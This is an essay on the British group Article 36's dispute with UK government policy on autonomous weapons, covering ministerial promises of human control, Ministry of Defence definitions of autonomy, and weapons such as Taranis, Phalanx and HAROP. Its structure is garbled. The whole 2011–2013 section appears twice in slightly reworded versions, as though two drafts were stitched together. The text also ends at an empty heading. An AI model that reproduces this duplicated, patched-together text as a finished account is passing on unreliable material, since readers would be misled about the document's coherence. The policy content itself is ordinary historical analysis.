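# Article 36 and UK government policy on autonomous weapons

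## The UK's promise of human control and the first critique, 2011–2013

Article 36 is a British non-profit organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do, mainly by pressing governments to agree new rules about them. Since 2013 it has disagreed with the UK government about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, use sensors to determine where and when to apply force, without a person choosing the specific target. That year, ministers promised that British weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise and asked what human control meant, and much of the argument since then has been about that question.

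Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded Article 36 in 2011, according to UIA's *Article 36*, an entry in a yearbook of international bodies. They named it after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. That clause, as quoted in ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, a check known as a weapon review. The organisation's staff had leading roles in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, and Article 36's *Who we are* lists a UK government arms-control centre among its past funders.

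Article 36 was interested in autonomous weapons before its quarrel with ministers. In March 2012 Bolton, Nash and Moyes, in *Ban autonomous armed robots*, compared armed robots with landmines. They argued that a robot might fire when a certain shape crosses its infrared sensor, much as a mine goes off when someone steps on it. In both cases a machine responds to a signal with violence, which they called "killing by machine". They wanted a red line at fully autonomous targeting, covering everything from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex systems then in development, though they allowed that missile defence might need separate thought.

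In *Killer robots debate gets serious*, Article 36 described itself as the first NGO to call for an international ban, but credited the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, with pushing for a prohibition since 2009. According to Stop Killer Robots' *First year of campaigning*, seven groups, including Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, met in New York in October 2012 and agreed to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Article 36 hosted the campaign's public launch in London in April 2013 and published its paper on UK policy to coincide with it.

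### How a sensor-triggered weapon works

The weapons at issue share a simple mechanism, which Moyes (2019), in *Target profiles*, called the "sensor-analysis-force process". Sensors produce data about the surroundings, such as heat or radar returns. Software then compares the data with a target profile, which Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, defined as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. If the data fit the profile, the weapon fires with no human intervention between the match and the shot.

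A profile is a proxy for the intended target. Designers who want a weapon to hit incoming missiles might specify the speed, heading and radar signature that such missiles usually have, but anything else that produces those readings will also trigger the weapon. The person who switches it on may know the profile and have some idea of what is likely to come within range but, as the ICRC (2026) stressed in a position paper, cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) says that people still decide to attack, but sensors and algorithms carry out the decision, and the people who made it never set the specific times and places at which force is used.

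How much this matters depends on the setting. A ship's gun on automatic for ten minutes in open water, firing only at objects that approach at missile speed, is much less likely to encounter something its operators did not expect than an aircraft that circles a town all afternoon looking for trucks.

Two rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, bear on that uncertainty. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from military targets and to aim only at the latter. Proportionality requires them to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Better sensors might one day be enough to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear uniforms, but the task is harder when they don't. Applying proportionality means weighing lives against military gain, and there is no agreed standard for comparing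 them.

### The promise and the doctrine

In early 2013 the only armed drone in British service was the Reaper, whose crew flew it remotely and commanded every weapon release. When peers asked about future systems, the junior defence minister Lord Astor of Hever stated in a written answer of 7 March that "no planned offensive systems" would have the capability "to prosecute targets without involving a human" in the command decision. He added that the ministry's science programme funded no research into fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 quoted the answer in its April paper, *Killer Robots*.

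Lord Astor went further on 26 March, telling the House of Lords that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist, according to Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), the official record. He said a few naval defences could run in automatic mode, but naval personnel would always be involved in "setting the parameters". Lord West of Spithead, a retired admiral, found this confusing. He saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes, and asked whether Britain was giving up on them. Lord Astor did not answer directly. He compared an automatic system to a car's automatic gearbox, which responds to a few stimuli in the same way each time. Fully autonomous systems, he said, would rely on artificial intelligence for high-level decisions, and their results might not be fully predictable. He then promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be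 under human control", a statement campaigners have quoted ever since.

The Ministry of Defence had already discussed the same possibility in Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). The note describes a drone that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor then authorises an attack, believing on the available information that it meets the legal rules, the attack is no different in law from one by a manned aircraft. From there, the ministry wrote, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire using its own sensors, or shared information, without going back to a human authority. This "would be entirely legal", it wrote, provided someone could show that the controlling system had appropriately assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict and satisfied the rules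 of engagement.

The surrounding paragraphs are much more cautious. The drafters noted that before any attack a system must verify that its targets are military, take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and ensure that incidental losses are not disproportionate. They expected this to remain a "severe technological challenge" for years for automated systems in anything but the simplest scenarios. They thought distinction and proportionality would probably need some form of artificial intelligence, and reported that most estimates put that five to fifteen years away. The Ministry of Defence also recorded that it had no current intention of developing systems without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain. The drafters considered the last person to authorise the activity legally responsible, and said that on long missions in complex settings that person or authority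 would have to keep some supervision throughout.

The note was not settled policy either. According to its preface, the contributors broadly agreed but had no consensus position, and the note was meant to stir up debate. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal, Shields explained that such notes do not go through the same rigorous staffing as formal doctrine, and called the legal and ethical chapter in many ways the most contentious. Still, the Chiefs of Staff had directed the note's publication, and in 2013 it was the most detailed public account of how the ministry thought the law would apply to a drone that fired by itself.

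### The April 2013 paper

Article 36 welcomed the ministers' commitments as a positive basis for policy and read them as permanently ruling out fully autonomous weapons. It objected that the doctrine note called this into question. One part of government had promised that humans would always be in control, while another had described an attack without human assessment of the target and said it could be lawful.

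Article 36's deeper objection was that the government had not defined "human control". Lord Astor's examples suggested that a person who sets a weapon's parameters controls it. Article 36 replied that nobody envisages a weapon, however autonomous, for which a human does not set some parameters of the mission. If that is enough, the promise excludes no conceivable weapon. *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), Article 36's press release for the paper, gave the example of a human ordering the deployment of a system that then selects and attacks individual targets on its own. A loose enough definition would count that order as human control, but Article 36 would not.

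The paper also criticised the doctrine's account of the law, which described proportionality and distinction as problems "particularly difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 thought the word "solve" wrongly implied that a definitive solution exists. Nobody can state the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. Lawyers and governments disagree about what belongs on each side of the balance and how to treat doubt, and the law develops as people argue over its terms, act within them and react to what others have done. A commander who applies the proportionality rule makes a moral judgement and so takes part in that process.

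A further step in the argument was that customary law draws its force from people repeatedly choosing to comply, and that this choice is meaningful only if they could have done otherwise. Hardly anyone would want to deploy a machine that was free to break the rules. A machine that applied them would therefore be doing something different in kind from what a commander does, even if its results were good.

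This argument does not depend on what computers can do, so it does not weaken as they improve. In *Killer robots debate gets serious*, Article 36 had warned fellow campaigners against tying their case too tightly to technical predictions. But the argument may not persuade someone who cares mainly about results. If software killed fewer civilians than tired and frightened soldiers do, that person would ask why the missing moral agent should count for more than the people spared. The doctrine note had made a similar point, that a robot cannot hate and could not be driven by anger to a massacre like My Lai. It also said that to a robotic system a school bus and a tank are merely algorithms in a program, and that a robot cannot imagine the repercussions of what it does. Article 36 called the note's legal reasoning naïve and did not mention that its pages on ethics raised several of the campaigners'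 own concerns.

The paper's argument was stronger for weapons already in service. In ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles and some "sensor-fuzed" munitions, a sensor rather than a person determines when the weapon fires. Article 36 observed that people defend these weapons as lawful because the operator understands what triggers the sensor and controls where or for how long it operates. Control over such a weapon therefore comes from limits on place, time and type of target, all of which a government could write down. The doctrine described some autonomous operation as "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and the surroundings uncluttered, but gave no guidance on how narrow the target indicators or the surroundings had to be. It defended two automatic systems in use in Afghanistan, Phalanx and C-RAM, which shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, on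 the grounds that a human could not react in time and that the damage averted justified the expected collateral damage. These are reasons for using the automatic mode, but they do not set limits on how large an area the weapon may cover or for how long.

Article 36's own standard was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It listed three requirements and said that there might be more:

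- **Information.** The operator and those planning the attack need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, of the mission's objectives, and of the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place.
- **Action.** A human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

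The words "individual attacks" matter because a judgement about proportionality concerns particular people in a particular place at a particular time, and a commander who approves a week of strikes in advance cannot make that judgement for each one. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of target, context and effects. It did not say where one attack ends and the next begins. A ship's crew that switches on its missile defences has taken a positive action, but without that boundary it is unclear whether the action covers the next ten minutes or the next ten hours. Article 36 later recognised the problem. A 2016 briefing, which it summarised in *Human control and autonomous weapons*, warned that states might interpret "an attack" more and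 more broadly until legal judgement was too diluted to mean anything. By then the organisation was also asking for predictable and reliable technology and for the possibility of timely intervention.

On these grounds, the April paper made three demands of the government. It should commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and spell out what that involved. It should strengthen its pledge not to develop weapons that lacked such control, including by telling British arms companies that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with UK policy. And it should recognise the need for an international treaty, although ministers had already replied that existing law was enough.

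The demand for detail was partly practical. Britain keeps its weapon reviews secret, and Article 36 pointed out that if reviewers treat human involvement as a condition of lawfulness, they need a definition of it. The demand for a treaty met stronger resistance, and not only from ministers. *Out of the loop*, a law article of the same period, called an outright ban insupportable in law, policy and "operational good sense", and argued that its supporters underestimated how far the law of armed conflict would control such weapons.

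### How far the contradiction is real

The April paper overstated its case that the promise and the doctrine conflict. Lord Astor said what Britain would do, while the doctrine note set out what the law would allow if a machine could pass the legal tests, and expressed doubt that one could for years. A government can give up something lawful, and Lord Astor himself told peers that rules of engagement may be stricter than the law. Article 36 quoted the note's "entirely legal" sentence with its condition attached, but left out the ministry's statement in the next paragraph that it had no current intention of developing such systems. It also presented other people's forecasts, which the note had reported, as the ministry's own belief that the necessary artificial intelligence would probably arrive in less than fifteen years.

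What survives is narrower, and I think harder for the government to answer.

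## The UK's promise of human control and the first critique, 2011–2013

Article 36 is a British non-profit organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do, mainly by pressing governments to agree new rules. Since 2013 it has disagreed with the UK government about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, use sensors to determine where and when to apply force, without a person choosing the specific target. Ministers promised that year that British weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise and asked what human control meant, and much of the argument since then has been about that question.

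Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded the organisation Article 36 in 2011, according to UIA's *Article 36*, an entry in a yearbook of international bodies. They named it after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. That clause, quoted by the Red Cross in ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, a check known as a weapon review. The organisation's staff had leading roles in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Article 36's *Who we are* lists a UK government arms-control centre among its past funders.

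Article 36's interest in autonomous weapons predated the quarrel with ministers. In March 2012 Bolton, Nash and Moyes compared armed robots with landmines in *Ban autonomous armed robots*. A robot might fire when a certain shape crosses its infrared sensor, much as a mine explodes when someone steps on it. In both cases a signal triggers violence automatically, which they called "killing by machine". They wanted a red line at fully autonomous targeting, covering everything from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex systems then in development, though they allowed that missile defence might need separate thought.

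Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes the organisation as the first NGO to call for an international ban, but credits the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, with pushing for a prohibition since 2009. Seven groups, including Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, met in New York in October 2012 and agreed to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First year of campaigning*. Article 36 hosted the campaign's public launch in London in April 2013 and published its paper on UK policy to coincide with it.

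### How a sensor-triggered weapon works

The weapons at issue all use what Moyes (2019), in *Target profiles*, called the "sensor-analysis-force process". Sensors produce data about the surroundings, such as heat or radar returns. Software then compares the data with a target profile, which Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, defined as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. If the data match the profile, the weapon fires without further human intervention.

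A profile is a proxy for the intended target. Designers who want to hit incoming missiles might specify the speed, heading and radar signature typical of such missiles, but anything else that produces those readings will also trigger the weapon. The person who switches it on may know the profile and have some idea of what is likely to come within range. But as the ICRC (2026) stressed in a position paper, that person cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. According to Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), people still decide to attack, but sensors and algorithms carry out that decision, and the people who made it never set the specific times and places of force.

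How much this matters depends on the setting. A ship's gun left on automatic for ten minutes in open water, firing only at objects that approach at missile speed, is unlikely to produce unexpected results, but an aircraft that circles a town all afternoon looking for trucks could easily do so.

Two rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, bear on that uncertainty. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from military targets and to aim only at the latter. Proportionality requires them to hold back if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Better sensors might one day solve the problem of recognising military targets, at least when fighters wear uniforms. But proportionality also requires someone to weigh civilian lives against military gain, and there is no agreed way to compare the two.

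### The promise and the doctrine

In early 2013 the only armed drone in British service was the Reaper, whose crew flew it remotely and commanded every weapon release. On 7 March, in a written answer about future systems, the junior defence minister Lord Astor of Hever told peers that "no planned offensive systems" would have the capability "to prosecute targets without involving a human" in the command decision. He added that the ministry's science programme funded no research into fully autonomous weapons. His answer appears in Article 36's April 2013 paper *Killer Robots*.

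Lord Astor went further on 26 March, when he told the House of Lords that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, if at all, according to Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), the official record. He said a few naval defences could run in automatic mode, but naval personnel would always be involved in "setting the parameters". Lord West of Spithead, a retired admiral, found the minister's answers confusing. He saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes, and asked whether Britain had stopped developing them. Lord Astor did not answer directly. He compared an automatic system to a car's automatic gearbox, which responds to a few stimuli in the same way each time. Fully autonomous systems, he said, would rely on artificial intelligence for high-level decisions, and their results might not be fully predictable. He then made the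 promise at the centre of the dispute: "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control."

The Ministry of Defence had already discussed the same possibility in Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). The note describes a drone that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, if the supervisor then authorises an attack, believing on the available information that it meets the legal rules, the attack is no different in law from one by a manned aircraft. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors, or on shared information, without going back to a human authority. It concluded that "this would be entirely legal", provided someone could show that the controlling system appropriately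 assessed the principles of the law of armed conflict and that the attack satisfied the rules of engagement.

The surrounding paragraphs are much more cautious. The Ministry of Defence noted that before any attack, a system must verify that its targets are military, take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and ensure that incidental losses are not disproportionate. It expected this to remain a "severe technological challenge" for some years for automated systems in anything but the simplest scenarios. It thought distinction and proportionality would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, which most estimates put between five and fifteen years away. It also stated that it had no current intention of developing systems without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain. In its view, legal responsibility stayed with the last person to authorise the activity,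 and that person would have to maintain some supervision throughout long missions in complex settings.

The note was also not settled policy. In the preface, the drafters claimed broad agreement among contributors but no consensus, and said they hoped to energise debate. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's own journal, Shields explained that such notes are not staffed as rigorously as formal doctrine, and called the legal and ethical chapter in many ways the most contentious. Still, the Chiefs of Staff had directed the note's publication, and Article 36 had few other sources on government policy apart from statements in Parliament.

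### The April 2013 paper

Article 36 welcomed the ministers' commitments, which it read as permanently ruling out fully autonomous weapons. But it objected that the doctrine note called this into question, because one part of government had promised that humans would always be in control while another had described an attack without human assessment of the target as potentially lawful.

Article 36's deeper objection was that the UK had not said what "human control" meant. Lord Astor's naval example suggested that a person who sets a weapon's parameters controls it. Article 36 replied that humans would set some mission parameters for any weapon anyone envisages, however autonomous. If that is enough, the promise excludes no weapon. Article 36 gave an example in the paper's press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013): a human orders the deployment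 of a system that then selects and attacks individual targets on its own. A loose enough definition would count that order as human control, but Article 36 would not.

Article 36 also objected to the doctrine's treatment of legal rules as problems with a definitive solution. The doctrine had described proportionality and distinction as problems that are "particularly difficult for a machine to solve". Nobody can state the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. Lawyers and governments disagree about what counts as civilian harm or military advantage and about how to treat doubt, and the law develops as people argue over its terms, act within them and react to what others have done. A commander who applies the rule makes a moral judgement and so takes part in developing the law.

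A further step in the argument was that customary law draws its force from people repeatedly choosing to comply, which they can do only if they are free to do otherwise. Hardly anyone would want to deploy a machine that was free to break the rules. So a machine that applied them would be doing something different in kind from what a commander does, even if its results were good.

This argument does not depend on what computers can do, so it does not weaken as they improve. Looking back on 2012, Article 36 had warned fellow campaigners against tying the case too tightly to technical predictions. But the argument may not persuade a reader who cares mainly about results. If software killed fewer civilians than tired and frightened soldiers do, such a reader would ask why the missing moral agent should count for more than the lives saved. The doctrine note had raised a version of that thought,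 saying that a robot cannot hate and that anger could not drive it to a massacre like the one US troops carried out at My Lai in 1968. It also gave the other side, saying that to a robotic system a school bus and a tank are merely algorithms, and that a robot cannot imagine the repercussions of what it does. Article 36 called the note's conception of the law "rather naïve" and did not mention that the note's ethical pages shared several of the campaigners' worries.

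The paper's argument was stronger for weapons already in service. Ship-mounted anti-missile guns and certain "sensor-fuzed" munitions can fire without a human approving each shot. Article 36 observed that people defend these weapons as lawful because the operator understands how the sensor works and controls where or for how long it operates. Control over such a weapon therefore comes from limits on place, time and type of target, which a government could write down. The doctrine described some autonomous operation as "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and the surroundings uncluttered, but Article 36 found no guidance on how to define either condition. The doctrine did defend Phalanx and C-RAM, two automatic systems used in Afghanistan to counter incoming fire, on the grounds that a human could not react in time and that the damage averted justified the expected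 collateral damage. That is a reason to use the automatic mode, but it does not settle how large an area the weapon may cover or for how long.

Article 36's own standard was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group listed three requirements and said there might be more. First, the operator and those planning the attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

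The phrase "individual attacks" matters because a judgement about proportionality concerns particular people in a particular place and time, and a commander who approves a week of strikes in advance cannot make that judgement for each of them. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of target, context and effects. It did not say where one attack ends and the next begins. A ship's crew that switches on its missile defences has taken a positive action, but without that boundary it is unclear whether the action covers the next ten minutes or the next ten hours. Article 36 later recognised the danger. In a 2016 briefing, which it summarised in *Human control and autonomous weapons*, it warned that states might interpret "an attack" more and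 more broadly, until human legal judgement was too diluted to mean anything. By then it was also asking for predictable and reliable technology and for the possibility of timely intervention.

The April paper therefore made three demands of the government. It should commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and explain what that involved. It should strengthen its pledge not to develop weapons that lacked such control, and tell arms companies that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with UK policy. It should also recognise the need for an international treaty, although ministers had already said that existing law was enough.

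Article 36 had a practical reason for demanding detail. Britain does not publish its weapon reviews, and the group pointed out that if reviewers treat human involvement as a condition for approval, they need a definition of it. Lawyers as well as ministers resisted the demand for a treaty. *Out of the loop*, a law article of the same period, called an outright ban insupportable in law, policy and "operational good sense", and argued that supporters of a ban underestimated how far the law of armed conflict would control such weapons.

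### How far the contradiction is real

Article 36 overstated its case that the promise and the doctrine conflicted. Lord Astor said what Britain would do, while the note set out what the law would allow if a machine could pass the legal tests, and described this as unlikely for years. A government can choose not to do something lawful, and Lord Astor himself told peers that rules of engagement may be stricter than the law. Article 36 quoted the "entirely legal" sentence with its condition attached, but left out the ministry's statement in the next paragraph that it had no current intention of developing such systems. It also presented other people's forecasts, which the note had reported, as the ministry's own belief that the necessary artificial intelligence would probably arrive in less than fifteen years.

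The remaining criticism is narrower and harder for the government to answer. In a short exchange on 26 March, Lord Astor said that the ministry "currently" had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention, which left room for a change of policy, but also that weapons would "always" be under human control. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, did much the same in a Commons debate on 17 June, according to Hansard (2013). He called the promise "an absolute guarantee" of human oversight, but ended by saying that Britain must "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", within international law.

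Burt also confirmed the reading of human control that Article 36 had feared. The Labour MP Paul Flynn asked him how a fully autonomous weapon differed from an existing one that works entirely automatically once someone has set it up. Burt answered that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". By that standard, the doctrine note's drone also has a human element, even when it fires on the basis of its own sensor data, because somebody has given it an area to search and a type of target to look for. The promise is consistent with the doctrine only because it forbids so little.

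Burt would have resisted this, since he placed lethal autonomous robots a step beyond automatic defences. But he had accepted a definition of them as weapons which "once activated, can select and engage targets without any further human intervention", and this seems to describe the naval gun as well. Lord Astor's gearbox example, which appealed to predictability, came closer to a real distinction, and the doctrine note's definition of autonomy was stricter still.

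His account of the law was also hard to follow. According to Hansard, he agreed that robots would not be able to meet the requirements of international humanitarian law, and concluded that existing law should prevent their development. But he also presented the decision not to develop them as more restrictive than the law required, which it could not be if the law already prohibited them.

In November 2014, Lord Astor gave a fuller account of human control in a reply that Article 36 published in *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*. He described the phrase "meaningful human control" as an emergent concept. He wrote that in UK operations a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons, and that in all but "a very small number of instances" a human had also acquired the target. His reply described current practice and did not set a minimum level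 of human control for future weapons.

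## The dispute over what counts as autonomous, 2014–2018

In 2014 states began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The UK government soon said that it was not developing LAWS and had no plans to. Article 36 and other British campaigners welcomed this commitment in a letter to the Foreign Secretary, included in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016). The commitment was separate from the one about human control. What it ruled out depended on which weapons the government counted as autonomous, and no existing weapon met the Ministry of Defence's definition.

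### Automated or autonomous

The definition comes from the 2011 doctrine note on drones (UK Ministry of Defence, 2011) that Article 36 criticised in 2013. In it, the Ministry distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". A commander tells it what result to bring about, and it chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a person may still be watching. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

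Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 then raised the threshold further, stating that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must understand a situation as well as a human does. Nobody could yet build such a machine, so no unmanned aircraft in service or in development counted as autonomous. The note said people would probably describe many future systems with very complex control rules as autonomous, but the military should still call them automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

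The ministry defined automation by predictability and autonomy by understanding, but a machine can lack both. Software that has no understanding and follows instructions so complex that its operator cannot predict what it will do is still automated under the 2011 rule.

The ministry said that companies and academics used the two words interchangeably and that no definition would satisfy everyone, so it wanted a simple one that made the difference clear. But the paper's own chapter on ethics departed from the definition by referring to "autonomous weapon systems such as C-RAM", the gun that shoots down incoming rockets. Drone Wars UK (2011), a campaign group, noticed within weeks that the definition differed substantially from the one many scientists and companies used.

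In August 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence replaced the note with full doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The doctrine kept the definition almost word for word but left out the gloss about self-awareness. It also shortened the passage that had alarmed Article 36 in 2013, keeping the drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor but cutting the reference to the "small technical step" from there to a drone that fires by itself. The ministry now wrote that it wanted "increasing automation, not autonomy", and that commanders and politicians were unlikely to want fully autonomous weapons, which could limit their own decisions.

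The 2017 text also gave the definition new importance. The ministry warned readers to take care with "automated" and "autonomous" because the British meanings "are tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons" and to the UK's interpretation of international law. It went on to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that they were unlikely to exist for many years, if at all.

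### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US Department of Defense had taken a different approach in November 2012, when its Directive 3000.09 defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's submission to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, compares this wording with the British definition. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used a similar test, whether weapons "can independently select and attack targets", according to *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control*, an Australian Army publication.

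Both tests concern what a weapon does after someone switches it on. Neither requires it to understand anything, so even a landmine can qualify. According to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, called a mine a very rudimentary autonomous weapon when she gave evidence in March 2023. She saw no problem with a definition that included equipment already in service. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons broadly but proposes to ban only those whose effects people cannot control and those that target people. It would limit where, for how long and against what the rest operate.

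Williams (2015), in *Democracy and regulating autonomous weapons*, illustrated the difference between the American and British definitions with two orders to a machine. The first was to destroy an incoming ballistic missile within a defined volume of space. The second was to work with friendly troops against insurgents sheltering among civilians in a city block, taking the utmost care to avoid civilian casualties and capturing insurgents alive where possible. A machine that can carry out the first order is autonomous under the American definition, but under the British definition it would have to carry out something close to the second.

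Two allies could therefore describe the same equipment in opposite ways. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the peers that at times one had said it used such systems only with human supervision, while the other said it did not have them and would never use them. The broader American definition brought more weapons under US policy but did not necessarily make that policy stricter. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Watts called an ambiguous and possibly elastic standard.

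Like Britain, Human Rights Watch called missile defences automatic, as Williams pointed out. Its 2012 report calling for a ban classed them this way because they are stationary, defensive and aimed at munitions. The British definition stood out because it also classed as automated everything between a missile-defence gun and a machine with human-level understanding.

### Article 36's objection and the Taranis drone

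Article 36 made its case against the definition in an April 2016 briefing, Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and restated it two years later in Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018). The argument runs in four steps:

1. The ministry defined autonomous weapons by abilities that, on its own account, no machine was likely to have for many years.
2. A promise not to develop such weapons therefore costs nothing, because nobody could build one anyway.
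3. Weapons that find and attack targets with less and less human involvement stay outside the category, so the promise does not restrain them.
4. A government that reserves the word "autonomous" for distant machines has little to contribute to international talks about the weapons that states are developing now.

Article 36 wrote that such promises "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on the development of weapons with more and more autonomy.

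A promise about a future technology can still be worth having if it binds later governments. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had fully developed them, and the United Nations Association – UK's *Killer robots* (2018) cites that ban as a success. But the phrases "no plans" and "no intention" leave a later minister free to change course, as Lord Astor's "currently" did in 2013.

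Article 36's example for the third step was Taranis, an experimental stealth drone in which both the ministry and the arms company BAE Systems were investing. In the Commons debate of June 2013, according to Hansard, an MP described it as a jet-propelled prototype that could search for, identify and locate enemies. In publicity quoted by the United Nations Association – UK, BAE presented it as a way to test the possibility of "the first ever autonomous stealthy" combat drone, which might eventually strike targets on another continent. Taranis had cost more than $185 million by the time BAE unveiled it in 2010. Article 36 wrote that Taranis had been testing autonomous capabilities, "including target location and engagement", and that this raised concerns about the UK's assurances.

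Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, Taranis was automated rather than autonomous, although BAE was advertising it as a step towards an autonomous combat aircraft. The ministry, which was BAE's customer, had said in its 2011 note that no unmanned aircraft then in development met the definition. The note, which includes a photograph of Taranis under construction, also warned that companies might call a system autonomous when the military would not.

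That supports Article 36's point about labels, but it does not show that Britain was breaking its promise about LAWS. Taranis was a test aircraft and had not entered service by 2018. The United Nations Association – UK, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, acknowledged that a human operator controlled it "for now". A drone can find a target by itself and still wait for a person to authorise the shot. The promise did not settle the important question of whether a successor to Taranis would have to wait for that authorisation.

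### Three weapons under three definitions

The definitions differ in how they classify existing weapons such as Phalanx, the gun that defends British ships against missiles. Phalanx can reportedly track up to six targets at once. Watts explained that in automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. The Ministry of Defence calls it "very highly automated". It is autonomous by the American definition, because it selects and engages targets after someone has switched it on, and by Article 36's definition, because its sensors determine when and where it fires.

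HAROP is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that flies over an area looking for something to attack. According to the United Nations Association – UK, its manufacturer advertises that it "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". If it does all this without an operator's approval, it is autonomous under the American and Article 36 definitions. The British would still call it automated, because matching sensor data to a target profile does not require understanding a commander's intent. Outsiders often cannot tell how much an operator does. Watts, who has catalogued such weapons from public sources, generally could not verify who or what authorises a strike.

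Samsung Techwin and Korea University designed an automatic sentry gun to help guard South Korea's border with the North. It combines surveillance, tracking, firing and voice recognition in a single unit. If its owners let it fire at people by itself, Britain would again call it automated, while the United States and Article 36 would call it autonomous.

So the British definition classifies all three weapons one way, and the other two definitions classify them the opposite way. None of the definitions distinguishes a gun that shoots down missiles from a gun that shoots people. Article 36 relies on further rules to do that, as Richard Moyes explained to peers in June 2023 (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

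Moyes would allow missile defence, which he thought people already used "in an effectively controlled manner". He placed HAROP on the boundary of what is acceptable. Users find it harder to predict what such a weapon will hit as its flight time, the area it covers and the complexity of its target profile increase. He therefore wanted users to understand what triggers the weapon and to be able to limit where and for how long it operates. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who gave evidence beside him, said that a munition meant to hit anti-aircraft batteries by homing in on their radar might instead hit a hospital with radar on its roof.

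Built-in limits help but may not be enough. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark examined Harpy, another radar-hunting munition from the same manufacturer. Harpy cannot fly beyond a set time or outside set boundaries, but it is apparently not designed to call off its attack if people unexpectedly come close to the radar.

Moyes would ban sentry guns that target people autonomously. He said the guns on the Korean border can do this, but nobody uses them in that mode. Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked whether he would keep to the ban if North Korea built an identical system, and Moyes thought he would. He granted that such guns had a military use but said the same was true of anti-personnel landmines, and he objected to machines "processing" people for death. He would also ban weapons that cannot be confined to a limited time and area, and weapons that go on learning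 new target profiles after launch. Asked about British civil servants, he said he did not feel conceptually "a million miles away from UK officials". By then, the ministry had dropped its old definition.

### The Lords' demand and the concept note

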